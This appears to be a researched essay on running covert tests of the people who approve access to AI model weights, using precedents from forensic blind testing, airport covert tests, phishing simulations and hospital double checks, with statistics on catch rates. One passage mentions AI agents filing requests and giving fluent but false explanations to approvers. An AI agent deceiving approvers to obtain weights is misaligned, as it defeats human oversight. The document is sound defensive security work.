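The laboratory's quality division makes samples with known expected answers and submits them as if they were real evidence. Before starting blind tests in each section, the division studied how real evidence arrived there and moved through the laboratory, so that the mock cases would follow the same path. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hund, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the division submitted 973 blind samples between 2015 and 2018, in fields from toxicology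 to fingerprints. Analysts completed 901 and recognized 51 as tests, between 5% and 6%. Tests can evidently stay hidden from experts who know that the programme exists, at least in a laboratory with a large and varied caseload. Invented requests for access to model weights would be harder to hide from a dozen approvers who know most of the requesters.

*Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports results from one section of a laboratory. Examiners there compare fired bullets and cartridge cases under a microscope to judge whether they came from the same gun. They can answer yes (an identification), no (an elimination) or inconclusive. Between December 2015 and June 2021 they completed 51 blind cases, and the laboratory rated none of the results unsatisfactory.

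But the examiners often gave no definite answer. The quality division knew whether the same gun had fired the items, and where the true answer was yes or no, examiners called 40.3% of the comparisons inconclusive, including 31% of those where the gun was the same and 74% of those where it was different. No results were unsatisfactory, which implies that none of the definite answers was wrong. If so, examiners recognized the same gun about 69% of the time and ruled out a different one only about 26% of the time.

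Neuman and colleagues had expected some inconclusive results, because some of the evidence was in poor condition. Bullets accounted for 61.8% of the inconclusive results. The examiner's identity, training and experience made no significant difference, and neither did the difficulty the laboratory had intended for the case. So the inconclusive answers may well have been honest. An examiner who can't tell should say so, because a guess could send the wrong person to prison.

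Even so, "no unsatisfactory result" means less when examiners can answer "inconclusive", because an examiner who did so for every comparison would never be wrong. The record is good evidence that Houston's examiners rarely make false identifications or eliminations, but much weaker evidence that they can usually tell two guns apart.

Approvers of weight access can also avoid deciding by ignoring a request or passing it to a colleague. Suppose an approver sees ten seeded requests, rejects six and leaves four unanswered. The catch rate is 100% if the lab counts only the requests the approver decided, and 60% if it counts all ten. The 60% figure measures scrutiny better, because an unanswered request may only mean that the approver was on holiday.

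An unanswered request can still go through if enough other approvers approve it, even when the software counts silence as a rejection, as Amazon's does. A requester might learn which colleagues always say yes. But approvers need a way to decline requests they cannot judge, as the Google engineers argued. The lab should therefore record those cases separately and follow each one to see whether somebody else approved it.

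### Errors planted in manuscripts

In GAO's tests, officials had to look beyond the application to find the fraud. Medical researchers have tested whether expert reviewers notice faults in the document itself. The *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) did this in two trials with its own referees, who review manuscripts and advise the editor whether to publish.

Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, added eight weaknesses to a paper that a journal had accepted. They sent it to 420 referees and got 221 reports back. On average, the referees commented on two of the eight weaknesses. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking referees to sign their reports helped them find more.

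*What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger trial. The researchers sent 607 referees three papers, one after another, each with nine major and five minor errors. The referees had volunteered for a trial of training, so they at least knew that researchers were studying their reviews. On average, they found 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Some received training between the papers, in a workshop or from a self-study package, but the training had little effect.

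The error they noticed most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. Over 60% of the referees who recommended rejecting a paper reported it, compared with fewer than 40% of the other referees. Many referees therefore recommended rejection without mentioning this error. An approver can likewise reject a seeded request for a reason unrelated to the planted defect, such as a missing ticket number. The lab should ask for a reason with every rejection and compare it with the defect. Otherwise it may credit approvers with noticing a defect they missed.

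Software reviewers have also been tested with planted faults. In one case, researchers sent flawed patches to Linux kernel maintainers who had not agreed to be tested.

### Undercover tests at US checkpoints

The best-known covert tests in the United States are at airport checkpoints. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security sends testers through with hidden weapons and mock explosives. The detailed results are secret, so the public figures come from leaks.

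*Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (ABC News, 2015) reported that screeners missed the test item in 67 of 70 tests. In one test, a screener patted down a tester who had set off an alarm but did not find the fake explosive taped to his back. The Department of Homeland Security reassigned the acting head of TSA and ordered retraining for screeners. After another round in 2017, ABC News put the failure rate at around 80%. The inspector general's public summary gave no rate but reported weaknesses in screener performance, equipment and procedures.

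These rates are far worse than at the European airport, where screeners found the item in 79% of covert tests, but part of the gap may be due to harder tests. The inspector general's testers were looking for weaknesses and probably hid things where they expected screeners to miss them. Neither leak gave enough detail to judge how hard they tried.

Results can also depend on who runs the tests. TSA staff had been running covert tests at their own airports, and the agency hired a contractor to test independently. GAO's 2016 aviation security report, which also covered threat image projection, found that screeners did worse in the contractor's tests. TSA officials concluded that the local tests had probably not measured screeners' performance accurately. The screeners may have known the local testers, or the testers may have made the tests too easy. A lab could get similarly inflated results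 if its security team tests approvers it works with every day.

Covert tests also do little good if nobody fixes the vulnerabilities they find. GAO reported in 2019 that, as of September 2018, TSA had formally resolved none of the nine vulnerabilities that its covert testers had submitted to a new repair process since 2015.

### What the failures have in common

In GAO's tests, the checkers who failed relied on something the applicant had given them. The NRC's examiner accepted a faxed certification, the state official accepted promises, the suppliers accepted a copy of a licence, and the Marketplace accepted forged identity documents. The bad applications were caught when somebody consulted a source the applicant did not control. Two regulators looked at an empty room and tried to check references, and a foreign supplier asked the state about the licence. These checks were not difficult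 or expensive, and in most of the failures the checker could have made a similar one.

To verify a request for access to model weights, an approver has to look up whether the requester is assigned to the project, or ask the project's lead, rather than rely on the reason in the request. A test of scrutiny should therefore include false requests that look legitimate. A lab that only plants visible defects, such as a duration longer than policy allows, will learn whether its approvers read requests but not whether they verify them.

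Telling the referees and airport screeners to check outside sources would not have helped, because what they missed was in the manuscript or on the passenger in front of them. Referees who read a whole paper still missed most of its errors, and the screener who missed the fake explosive had patted the passenger down after the alarm.

Hardly any of these failures would have stood out in ordinary records. The bogus company had a valid licence, the third regulator had made its visit, and the Marketplace had marked an invented income as confirmed. The testers could recognize the mistakes because they had made up the applications.

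## Building and running a bad request for weight access

No AI lab or cloud company appears to have published an account of putting known bad requests into a live approval queue and counting how many were approved, so a lab that wants to run this test has no example to copy.

*Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest match. In an access review, managers check the permissions their staff already hold and revoke those nobody needs. The researchers gave 102 students 160 permissions from a fictitious marketing department, half of them proper and half excessive, with a one-page description of what each team did. Because the researchers knew which permissions were excessive, they could count both the excessive ones students kept and the proper ones they revoked. The reported averages imply that students revoked about 76% of the excessive permissions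 and 12% of the proper ones, at roughly eight seconds per decision. In a real company's review cited in the paper, managers revoked 1.2% of permissions. Ten experts guessed that about 23% of permissions are excessive in a typical large or medium-sized organization, but nobody knew which of the company's permissions were excessive, so nobody can say how many its managers missed.

People who jointly control cryptocurrency wallets have a similar problem, since one bad approval can empty the wallet. SEAL's *SFC*, a security checklist for such groups, calls for a practical skills assessment before anyone may sign, independent checks of every transaction and yearly emergency drills, but not for testing signers with unannounced bad transactions.

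The procedure therefore has to draw on several sources. Houston's crime laboratory has published how it files realistic tests, keeps examiners' conclusions separate and learns from the tests that staff recognize. Companies that send their staff fake phishing emails have a method for grading how hard the emails are to spot. The choice of defects, the safeguards on release and the treatment of AI tools are proposals based on how approval systems work and have no public track record.

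### Choosing the defect

A seeded request needs a defect that written policy clearly forbids. Five kinds suit access to weights.

| Defect | Example | Where an approver can find it |
|---|---|---|
| The reason does not need weights | Counting how often a model refuses harmful prompts, which works through the ordinary programming interface | The stated reason |
| Excessive scope or duration | Every model for 60 days, to debug one of them | The form and the limits in the policy |
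| Requester outside the project | An engineer who moved to another team last month | The project's staff list |
| Destination outside the protected environment | Copying weights to a general storage bucket | The list of permitted locations |
| Code that does not match its description | A script for "summary statistics" that also writes out the full weights | The code |

An approver can notice the first two by reading the form with the policy in mind. To notice the others, the approver has to open something besides the form, so a lab needs some of each kind.

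Vague policies make it hard to write a good test. If the rule is that access should last no longer than necessary, two sensible approvers can disagree about whether two weeks is too long. A two-week request is clearly bad if policy limits access to seven days without a director's agreement and no director has agreed. Scope needs an equally clear rule. Google Cloud lets its staff request access to either a single resource or a whole project, and a request for the whole project when the reason concerns one file is a good test only if policy requires the narrower choice. A lab that struggles to write seeded requests may discover that its approvers have no clear rules to apply.

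Each bad request should have one defect and be correct in every other way, with a valid ticket number and a real model name. Otherwise an approver may reject it because of some other mistake. Before the lab files the request, two people who know the policy but did not write the request should judge it separately, using only records that approvers can see. If they disagree, the lab should drop the request.

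This check matters because testers make mistakes too. Hundl and colleagues report that in Houston, every unexpected result in the first three years came from mistakes in preparing the test. The quality division once contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine, and the analyst correctly reported both drugs. A lab that skips the check may blame an approver for a correct decision.

### Grading the difficulty

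A catch rate means little unless readers know how hard the bad requests were to spot. Suppose approvers catch 90% of easy seeded requests and 50% of hard ones. A lab that uses equal numbers of each will report 70%. If it uses only easy ones the next quarter, it will report 90%, although its approvers have not improved.

Phishing tests have the same problem, because some fake emails fool far more people than others. The *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) explains how to grade these emails with a method from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that combines two scores.

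One score is the number of cues, the features of an email that might give it away or tempt the reader to click. The guide lists 23 kinds, including spelling mistakes, a disguised link, a generic greeting and a sense of urgency. Every instance counts, so five spelling mistakes are five cues. Emails with fewer cues are harder to detect. The guide calls up to 8 cues "few", 9 to 14 "some" and 15 or more "many".

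The other score, premise alignment, measures how well the email's story fits the people who receive it. The tester gives each of five elements an even number from 0 to 8:

premise alignment = *E*₁ + *E*₂ + *E*₃ + *E*₄ − *E*₅

The elements are how closely the email mimics a workplace process (*E*₁), its relevance to the recipients' work (*E*₂), its fit with current events (*E*₃), worry about the consequences of not clicking (*E*₄) and previous training or warnings about this kind of email (*E*₅). The last is subtracted because training helps people detect the email. Totals run from −8 to 32. A total of 10 or below is weak, 11 to 17 is medium and 18 or above is strong. The two categories together give the difficulty:

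| | Strong alignment | Medium alignment | Weak alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few cues | Very difficult | Very difficult | Moderately difficult |
| Some cues | Very difficult | Moderately difficult | Moderately to least difficult |
| Many cues | Moderately difficult | Moderately difficult | Least difficult |

For a fake overdue invoice sent to a finance department, a tester might give 6 points for mimicking a process, 8 for relevance, 2 for current events and 4 for consequences, then subtract 4 for training. The total is 16, which is medium. An email with that score is very difficult to detect if it has five cues and moderately difficult if it has sixteen.

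Premise alignment applies quite well to access requests. An approver is more likely to believe a request from a known interpretability researcher in the week after a new model finishes training than the same request from someone in sales. Cues apply less well, because the scale covers only what recipients can see in the email. A request may contain nothing odd and still be easy to catch by checking the staff list. A lab should therefore also grade how much checking it takes to find the defect: none beyond reading the form, one look at a record approvers normally use, or more work, such as reading code or asking the project's lead.

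NIST's cut-off points come from phishing data, so a lab has no reason to expect the same numbers to work for its own requests. Dawkins and Jacobs tell organizations to adapt the scale and then apply it consistently. The lab should also check whether approvers miss more of the requests it graded as hard. The difficulty Houston intended made no significant difference to how often firearms examiners answered "inconclusive", so testers can misjudge what experts find hard.

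Grades also help to interpret a miss. Dawkins and Jacobs suggest that a high click rate on one of the phishing emails that are easiest to spot may show a need for more or different training. Similarly, two approvals for a 60-day request when the limit is seven days would be more worrying than two approvals for a 400-line script with one bad line.

### Filing it under a real name

The request has to arrive the way real ones do. Houston's analysts can see who asked for each analysis, so several police officers let the quality division submit requests in their names. The division tells the officer about each test after submitting it, so that the officer will recognize the case if an analyst phones with a question.

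An AI lab can likewise file a seeded request under the name of an employee who has agreed to it. The control team, the few people who know a test is running and can stop it, should brief the employee beforehand because an approver may send a message within minutes. They agree on answers to likely questions and keep a copy of the conversation. If the approver asks directly about the defect ("are you still on this project?"), the employee should tell the truth, since asking was the right check. Lying would test whether the approver can resist deception, which is a job for a red-team exercise.

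In Houston's forensic testing programme, case managers stand between the people who request tests and the analysts. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, a law review article on the programme, says that blind testing depends on this arrangement. Most AI labs have no such separation. The article also reports that a US presidential advisory panel recommended in 2016 that neither the examiner nor anyone the examiner deals with should know the right answer. An AI lab cannot fully meet that standard if approvers can talk to the requester, who knows the request is a test. Saving a record of the conversation at least lets someone check later whether the requester gave the answer away.

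The panel also wanted people with no stake in the results to run or oversee such studies. Houston's quality division is separate from the laboratory sections and reports directly to executive management. In an AI lab, the control team should not report to the manager responsible for the approvers.

### Adding a proper twin

For each bad request, the control team should also write a proper one that matches it in everything but the defect. If the bad request is for 30 days of access to one model, the proper one might be for two days of access to a similar model, with a reason of about the same length. Both go through the queue under the names of consenting employees.

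The twins, which are proper requests, help a lab detect approvers who recognize the control team's style. If the control team writes only bad requests, such an approver can reject everything in that style and score 100% without checking anything. With twins in the queue, the same approver would reject the proper requests too. If approvers reject 80% of the bad requests and 75% of the twins, the lab has learned that they can spot the control team's writing. The lab can find most other false rejections by reading the rejections in its log.

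The two requests in a pair should go to different approvers, or to the same approvers several weeks apart. In Houston, two analysts who worked near each other received parts of the same drug sample at the same time, noticed that their measurements were almost identical, and realized that it was a test. Supervisors there now assign test drug cases to analysts who do not work side by side.

Twins take up approvers' time, and the employees named on them get no access. A lab short of approver time or employees to name could instead use real requests that closely resemble the bad ones, once someone has confirmed that they were proper. These will match the bad requests less closely than twins do, but the lab won't have to make them up.

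### Making approval harmless

Approvers will approve some seeded requests, so the lab has to make sure those approvals have no effect. Houston had to keep its invented evidence out of real police records. It uses staff members' fingerprints, registered under false names in a local database, and limits the tests to property and other non-violent crimes because examiners search only the local database for those. DNA profiles from test samples stay out of the national database because they match an internal list.

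The safest place to block a seeded request for weights is the service that releases the decryption key. The control team adds the request's number to a private list before filing the request. When the approvals come in, the service looks up the number and withholds the key if the number is on the list. If the service can't reach the list, it should release no keys until it can. The lab should first test this on a system that holds no real weights.

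The lab could instead release a decoy, such as a file of random numbers with the same size and format as the weights. This would also test whether its monitoring detects someone copying the file somewhere forbidden. The decoy must never share a storage location or key with the real weights. A lab that only wants to test its approvers doesn't need a decoy.

Phishing tests show how easily a marking can reveal a test. According to *Identify a Phishing Security Test (PST)*, by the training company KnowBe4, every simulated phishing email it sends contains "X-PHISHTEST" by default in its header, the technical information that mail programs usually hide. Customers can choose a different marking, but recipients can look for that one too. In *Create rule based on email header* (2020), a thread on Microsoft's support site, an anonymous user asked whether Outlook could filter messages by that header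 and learned that it could. An employee who filtered out the tests this way might still fall for a real attack.

Visible warnings can have a similar effect. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a company put warnings on simulated emails but not on real ones that its filter flagged as suspicious but let through. Employees might have come to associate the warnings with exercises, according to the paper. An access portal should therefore show approvers and requesters the same fields, statuses and emails for a seeded request as for any other. Even the status "approved, key not issued" would reveal the test if approvers could look it up.

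A requester must not be able to set the marking either. If requesters could switch off an access system's alarms by ticking a box marked "test", a thief would do so. Email systems often treat marked tests more leniently. For example, Cisco tells customers how to set up its email gateway so that none of its security components stop a phishing simulator's messages. The gateway recognizes these messages by the machine that sent them, so labeling a message as a test isn't enough to get this treatment.

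Marking a request as a test in the lab's system should only ever take access away, so that someone who marks a real theft as a test gets no key. Alarms should go off as usual, and the control team can explain the test to whoever responds.

The marking also has to settle any later dispute over whether a request was a test, because someone caught stealing can claim to have been running one. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Nickolas Sharp, an engineer at the network equipment maker Ubiquiti, used his trusted access to steal gigabytes of confidential data, then posed as an anonymous hacker and demanded $1.9 million for its return. Bloomberg Law's *Engineer Gets 6 Years After Saying His Theft Made Ubiquiti Safer* (2023) reports that Sharp said the plan had begun as an "unsanctioned security drill". The judge rejected the claim.

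Someone caught making a real request for the weights could claim it was a test. To prepare for this, a lab can store a dated record of each seeded request before filing it, and ensure that no single member of the control team can add or change records. If a suspicious request has no earlier record, investigators should treat it as real, even if someone claims it was a test. This applies to members of the control team too, since they know best how to disguise a theft as a test.

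### Collecting the votes

Approvers should vote without seeing each other's decisions. Houston's forensic laboratory does something similar in some firearms cases. The second examiner normally sees the first one's notes and conclusions, but the laboratory hides them in what it calls blind verifications. In 8 of the first 40 blind verifications, the two examiners reached different conclusions and had to discuss the evidence. They eventually agreed every time, but some of those differences might have gone unnoticed if the second examiner had seen the first one's work.

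With two approvers and a quorum of two, one rejection decides the outcome, and software that closes the request at that point will never record the other vote. The lab should keep every request open until both approvers have voted or the deadline has passed. If it did this only for tests, approvers could recognize a test because it stayed open after a rejection.

For each vote, the lab should record the decision, the time, the reason, any questions the approver asked and, where the software allows it, which linked records the approver opened. In the phishing study, the company did not log who had opened the emails, so the researchers could not tell an employee who resisted an email from one who never saw it. They also counted people who typed false passwords into the fake website as victims, because the company did not check the passwords. Similarly, an approver might vote yes and then immediately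 report the request to security. The lab should count that vote as a miss but also record the report. Google Cloud's log has no response time for requests that lapsed through inactivity, so a lab with a similar tool would have to track those separately.

### One request from draft to debrief

The invented lab, with its 12 approvers and 300 requests a month, might run a test like this. Its policy allows access to a model's weights only for people on the project's staff list.

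The control team looks for an engineer who has actually left a project recently, so that it doesn't have to falsify the staff list. It finds one who moved off an evaluation project three weeks ago and agrees to take part. The draft request is for two days of read access to one model, to rerun a failed evaluation. The ticket is real, the duration is within the limit, and the evaluation requires the weights. The only defect is that the engineer is no longer on the project. The team grades the request as moderately hard, because the story is plausible but a look at the staff list exposes the defect. Two colleagues who know the policy check the draft separately and agree that approvers must reject it. The twin will come from an engineer still on the project, who will request access to a similar model two weeks later.

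On Monday the control team registers the request, confirms that the release service will withhold the key, and briefs the engineer. The engineer files the request on Tuesday at 10:40. The first approver messages the engineer to ask whether the request is for the failed run, hears that it is, and approves it at 11:02. The second approver opens the staff list and rejects the request at 14:15, giving the missing name as the reason.

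On Wednesday the control team asks each approver whether they thought the request might be a test. Neither did. The team then reveals that it was, and the first approver explains that the engineer had been on the project for a year and that the portal doesn't show the staff list. The team records one catch and one miss for the individual votes, and a catch for the quorum. It also confirms that the rejection named the planted defect.

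The debrief has shown that a simple change to the portal could make it check the staff list itself and refuse requests from people who are not on it. Once it does, the lab should stop testing approvers with requests from people who are not on the list, because the test would only measure the software. The control team also stops using this request, since two approvers now know it.

### How approvers recognize tests

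Houston's analysts recognized about 11% of the completed drug tests as tests, but only 3% of those in toxicology. They spotted some because the handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer, so the quality division began to write messily or with the wrong hand. Several blood kits stood out because they arrived together with consecutive case numbers. One firearms examiner recognized a gun from the laboratory's own collection. In a fingerprint case, the quality division's name was on the custody record because it had collected the item from the police property room.

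Similar clues can reveal that an access request is a test. The control team may write longer and tidier reasons than busy researchers do, or file all its tests at the end of the month. The same few consenting employees may keep appearing as requesters. Approvers who sit near the requester may know that nobody is doing the work described, and an approver who has just had a debrief may tell colleagues about the test. The lab can reduce these risks by copying the wording and timing of real requests, recruiting more employees and spreading the tests over the year.

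It also has to check whether people recognize the tests. In Houston, an analyst who correctly identifies a test and explains how they recognized it gets a coffee shop gift card, and a wrong guess costs a dollar. The explanations have helped to improve the tests, though Hundl and colleagues say the reward also made analysts hyperaware of the programme. Some analysts may have recognized a test and kept quiet, so the true number of recognized tests may be higher than the 51 on record. Correct guesses can also be luck. One examiner identified a test because the gun "smelled familiar", despite never having handled it.

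A lab can better estimate how often approvers recognize tests by asking them "test or real?" after a random selection of requests that includes real ones. If they say "test" for 9 of 30 test requests and 8 of 30 real ones, they are guessing. If they say it for 20 of the test requests and 2 of the real ones, the tests have a recognizable style. The lab can also ask a colleague who has never been an approver to sort a mix of requests into test and real.

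The catch rate is harder to interpret when approvers recognize some requests as tests. Suppose they reject 14 of 20 seeded requests but recognized 4 of those 14 as tests. The catch rate is 70% if the lab includes the recognized requests and about 63% (10 of 16) if it excludes them. The lab should report both figures because neither is clearly right. An approver may reject a recognized test without checking it, but careful readers may also be the most likely to notice something odd.

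### When AI tools write or summarize requests

Many approvers may never read the full request. The access-management company Zluri sells software that labels requests "Approval Recommended", "Review Carefully" or "Potential Risk Detected". Approvers can still see the details, but Zluri says it aims to spare them from interpreting those details. An AI tool could write a similar verdict on a request for weights.

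If approvers see a tool's recommendation, a seeded request measures the approver and the tool together. The lab may care most about this combined result, since both will review real requests, but it hides how much the approver contributes. Suppose approvers cast 40 votes on seeded requests. The tool flagged the defect in 25 cases, and approvers rejected 24 of them. It recommended approval in the other 15, and approvers rejected 3. Approvers caught 27 of 40 overall, or about 68%, but only 20% when the tool missed the defect. The lab can calculate this difference only if it saves what the tool displayed for each request. It also has to repeat the test when it changes the tool, because the old result may no longer hold.

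Baumer and colleagues tested a cruder kind of recommendation. The software preselected "accept" for every permission for a third of the students, and "reject" for another third. Students with "accept" preselected took about a quarter less time than those with no preset, and accepted 58.7% of permissions against 57.8%, with no loss of accuracy. Preselecting "reject" lowered acceptance to 51.8% but did not make the decisions more accurate. The experts interviewed for the study had worried that reviewers would go along with the preset answer, but only two of the 102 students accepted or rejected everything, each in line with the preset.

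This is mildly reassuring, but a preset that is the same for every permission gives the reviewer no information. An AI summary that is usually right gives approvers a much better reason to stop checking. A lab could measure the effect by hiding the summary for a random share of all requests, seeded and real, and comparing catch rates with and without it. The summarizing tool must not have access to the private list of tests, or its summaries could reveal the tests to approvers.

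AI agents, programs that carry out tasks largely on their own, may also file requests. A seeded agent request should come from the same software as the agent's real requests and follow their usual format, and the employee responsible for the agent should consent to it. If approvers can question the agent, the control team needs a record of its answers, because a fluent but false explanation makes the test harder than the team intended. The lab should seed human and agent requests separately and report a catch rate for each. An agent may file far more requests than a person does, and approvers who question a colleague carefully may approve an agent's fortieth request of the day with little scrutiny.

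## How many tests are needed, and what a second approver adds

The invented lab handles 3,600 requests a year and seeds one in fifty, which makes 72 seeded requests. Two approvers vote on each, so the lab collects 144 votes, or 12 per approver. Suppose the approvers block 65 of the 72. The quorum's catch rate is then 90%, but another 72 requests of the same difficulty could easily have given 85% or 94%.

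### What 65 out of 72 can show

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value about 95% of the time. Statisticians have several formulas for it. Wilson's works well for small samples and for rates near 100%, where the simplest formula can give limits above 100%. With an observed catch rate *c*, *n* tests and *z* = 1.96, the limits are

(*c* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*c*(1 − *c*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

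For 65 caught out of 72, the interval runs from about 81% to 95%, so the quorum may be letting through anywhere from one bad request in twenty to almost one in five. The interval accounts only for chance. If the seeded requests are easier to spot than real bad ones, the true catch rate could be well below 81%.

Detecting a change from one year to the next takes even more tests. If the true catch rate fell from 90% to 80%, the share of bad requests that get through would double. To have an 80% chance of detecting that fall with a standard significance test, the lab would need about 200 seeded requests in each year, nearly three times as many as it has.

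Scores for individual approvers are much less certain. An approver who catches 9 of 12 bad requests has an interval from 47% to 91%. If all 12 approvers were equally good and each caught 75% of bad requests in the long run, chance alone would usually give the best of them at least 11 out of 12 and the worst 7 or fewer. A manager would wrongly conclude that one was excellent and another was poor. Buser and colleagues found that even a modestly reliable score takes about 100 tests, far more than 12, so the lab should use each approver's votes only in the group's total.

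### What a clean record proves

Approvers who have missed nothing may still have a high miss rate, because a short run of successes is easy to get by luck. If the true miss rate were 26%, the chance of catching 10 bad requests in a row would be 0.74¹⁰, or about 5%. So 10 tests without a miss rule out miss rates above 26%, at 95% confidence, and nothing lower. In general, the highest miss rate that *n* clean tests leave open is

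1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Tests, all caught | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 72 | 4% |
| 299 | 1% |

For more than about 30 tests, dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same answer. With one miss, the lab needs 93 tests instead of 59 to keep the limit at 5%.

The lab has to choose the number of tests in advance. If it keeps testing until the approvers catch 10 test requests in a row and reports only those 10, almost any team will eventually produce a clean record.

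### The arithmetic of two approvers

If each approver misses 20% of bad requests and their misses are independent, both will miss 4% of them. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, does the same calculation for inspectors. If each inspector independently finds 70% of defects, two will find 91% between them and three will find 97.3%. But Cymek adds that people who repeat each other's work are rarely independent, which makes the real gain hard to predict.

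A correlation, *r*, expresses how far two approvers tend to miss the same requests. It is 0 if their misses are unrelated and 1 if they always miss the same ones. If each has a miss rate *m*, then

joint miss rate = *m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

With *m* = 0.2 and *r* = 0.5, the joint miss rate is 0.04 + 0.08, or 12%. The second approver cuts the miss rate from 20% to 12%, compared with 4% if the two approvers' misses were independent.

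| Each approver misses | Both miss, *r* = 0 | Both miss, *r* = 0.5 | Both miss, *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 12% | 20% |
| 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 10% |
| 2% | 0.04% | 1.02% | 2% |

The last row shows that correlation matters most when approvers rarely miss bad requests. Two approvers who each miss 2% would both miss about one bad request in 2,500 if their misses were independent, but about one in 100 if their misses had a correlation of 0.5.

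Nuclear engineers have long allowed for this. In *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, Bell and Swain (1983) tell analysts to judge how much two operators depend on each other. For rare errors, the chance that the second operator also fails is 5% if dependence is low, 15% if it is moderate and 50% if it is high. In their worked example, an operator under stress has a 2% chance of forgetting to start cooling the reactor down. A second operator is in the control room but busy giving a colleague instructions by phone. Bell and Swain estimated by judgement, not measurement, that the second operator would catch about half of the first one's errors, giving a joint error rate of 1.02%, as in the table.

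### Why approvers miss the same requests

Two approvers with the same training have the same gaps in their knowledge of warning signs. They also see the same form, so if the portal doesn't show the project's staff list, neither will notice that a requester has left the project unless one of them looks it up. The first to vote may also expect the second to catch anything serious, while the second may assume that the first has already checked.

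Differences in difficulty have the same effect, even if the approvers never influence each other. Suppose half of the bad requests are so easy that nobody misses them, and each approver misses 40% of the rest. Each approver then misses 20% of bad requests overall. Both miss 16% of the hard ones, so both miss 8% of all bad requests, double the 4% expected if their misses were independent.

These causes need different remedies. Hiding the first vote makes it harder for the second approver to rely on it, but doesn't supply information missing from the form.

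### Double-checking in hospitals

Hospitals have the most evidence on what a second person adds, because many require two nurses to check a drug before giving it to a patient. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* (2026) reports a randomized trial with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals. In two-hour simulations, pairs of nurses prepared and gave medicines, some with planted errors. A single nurse checked each dose in one condition, while in the other both nurses separately checked details such as the drug and the dose.

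One nurse caught 66.3% of the errors, and two caught 77.7%. If two nurses had each checked as well as one nurse alone, and their misses had been unrelated, they would have caught about 89%. Putting the trial's figures into the formula gives a correlation of about 0.5. But this figure also includes the effect of what psychologists call social loafing, because some nurses checked less well when they knew that a colleague would check too. The effect was clearest among nurses with less than five years' experience, whose detection rate was 26% higher when they checked alone than when they were the first of two.

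For those less experienced nurses, a second check had no measurable benefit. They caught 73% of errors alone and 67% in pairs, a difference that could be due to chance. Experienced nurses caught 63.2% alone and 82.5% in pairs, close to the 86% expected if the two checks were independent. A lab should therefore not assume the same correlation for all its approvers. The independent checks also took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines, and the researchers suggest that hospitals might gain more from improving single checks.

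The nurses in the trial had to check separately, but nurses on ordinary wards rarely do. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers followed 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of these, but only 36 (1%) got an independent one. In 92.5% of cases the check was "primed", meaning that one nurse told the other something that might influence the answer, such as the dose to expect. An audit that counted second signatures would have shown high compliance because it would have included the primed checks.

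The required double checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher, so the study can't exclude a moderate benefit. When double checks were optional and nurses did one, the odds of an error were 29% lower. Nurses who choose to ask for a second opinion may take it more seriously, though they may also differ from their colleagues in other ways. Each double check took 6.4 minutes on average.

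Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies, ten on what affects whether nurses do these checks and four on ways to increase adherence. Interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a free colleague and a belief that the check was unnecessary all contributed to missed checks. Earlier research they discuss suggests that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior's work, and that each checker may leave the responsibility to the other. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, calls the second checks its researchers observed "largely performative".

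The research as a whole doesn't settle whether double-checking prevents errors in practice. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a 2020 review, found 13 studies. As Zhao and colleagues summarize it, only three were of good quality. One linked double checks to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third measured only whether nurses did the checks.

ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* defends second checks, citing studies in which they caught 58% and 95% of errors. It also cites a 2010 simulation in which a second nurse used a checklist to look for medicines meant for a different patient. Nurses caught 15% of these errors with an ordinary checklist and 80% with one that told them to verify the patient's identity. Telling approvers exactly what to look up may therefore help a lab more than adding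 another approver with the same vague form.

Cymek tested whether it matters if the second person sees the first person's answer. In two laboratory experiments, people searched simulated mammograms for rare targets, either alone or as one of two inspectors working in turn. When the second inspector couldn't see the first one's marks, neither reduced their effort. Second inspectors who could see the marks spent significantly less time searching. Pairs still found more targets than people working alone in both experiments. But in an earlier experiment that Cymek describes, people monitoring a simulated chemical plant checked so much less when they had a partner that the two together checked no significantly larger share of the automated decisions than one person did alone.

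The hospital and laboratory results support hiding the first approver's vote from the second. But an AI lab has to measure its own correlation rather than adopt one from those results, because its approvers work under different conditions. They review written requests at their desks, often with time to look things up.

### Estimating the correlation from seeded requests

If the lab records both votes separately, its 72 seeded requests contain what it needs. Suppose the votes fell out like this:

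| Votes on a seeded request | Requests |
|---|---|
| Both approvers rejected it | 50 |
| One rejected it and the other approved it | 15 |
| Both approved it | 7 |

The approvers missed 15 + (2 × 7) = 29 times in 144 votes, so the individual miss rate is about 20%. The joint miss rate is 7 out of 72, or 9.7%. Rearranging the formula gives

*r* = (joint miss rate − *m*²) ÷ *m*(1 − *m*) = (0.097 − 0.041) ÷ 0.161 ≈ 0.35

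The two approvers jointly missed 7 of the 72 requests, whereas independent approvers would have jointly missed about 3. When one approver missed a request, the other missed it 48% of the time (14 ÷ 29), compared with 20% overall.

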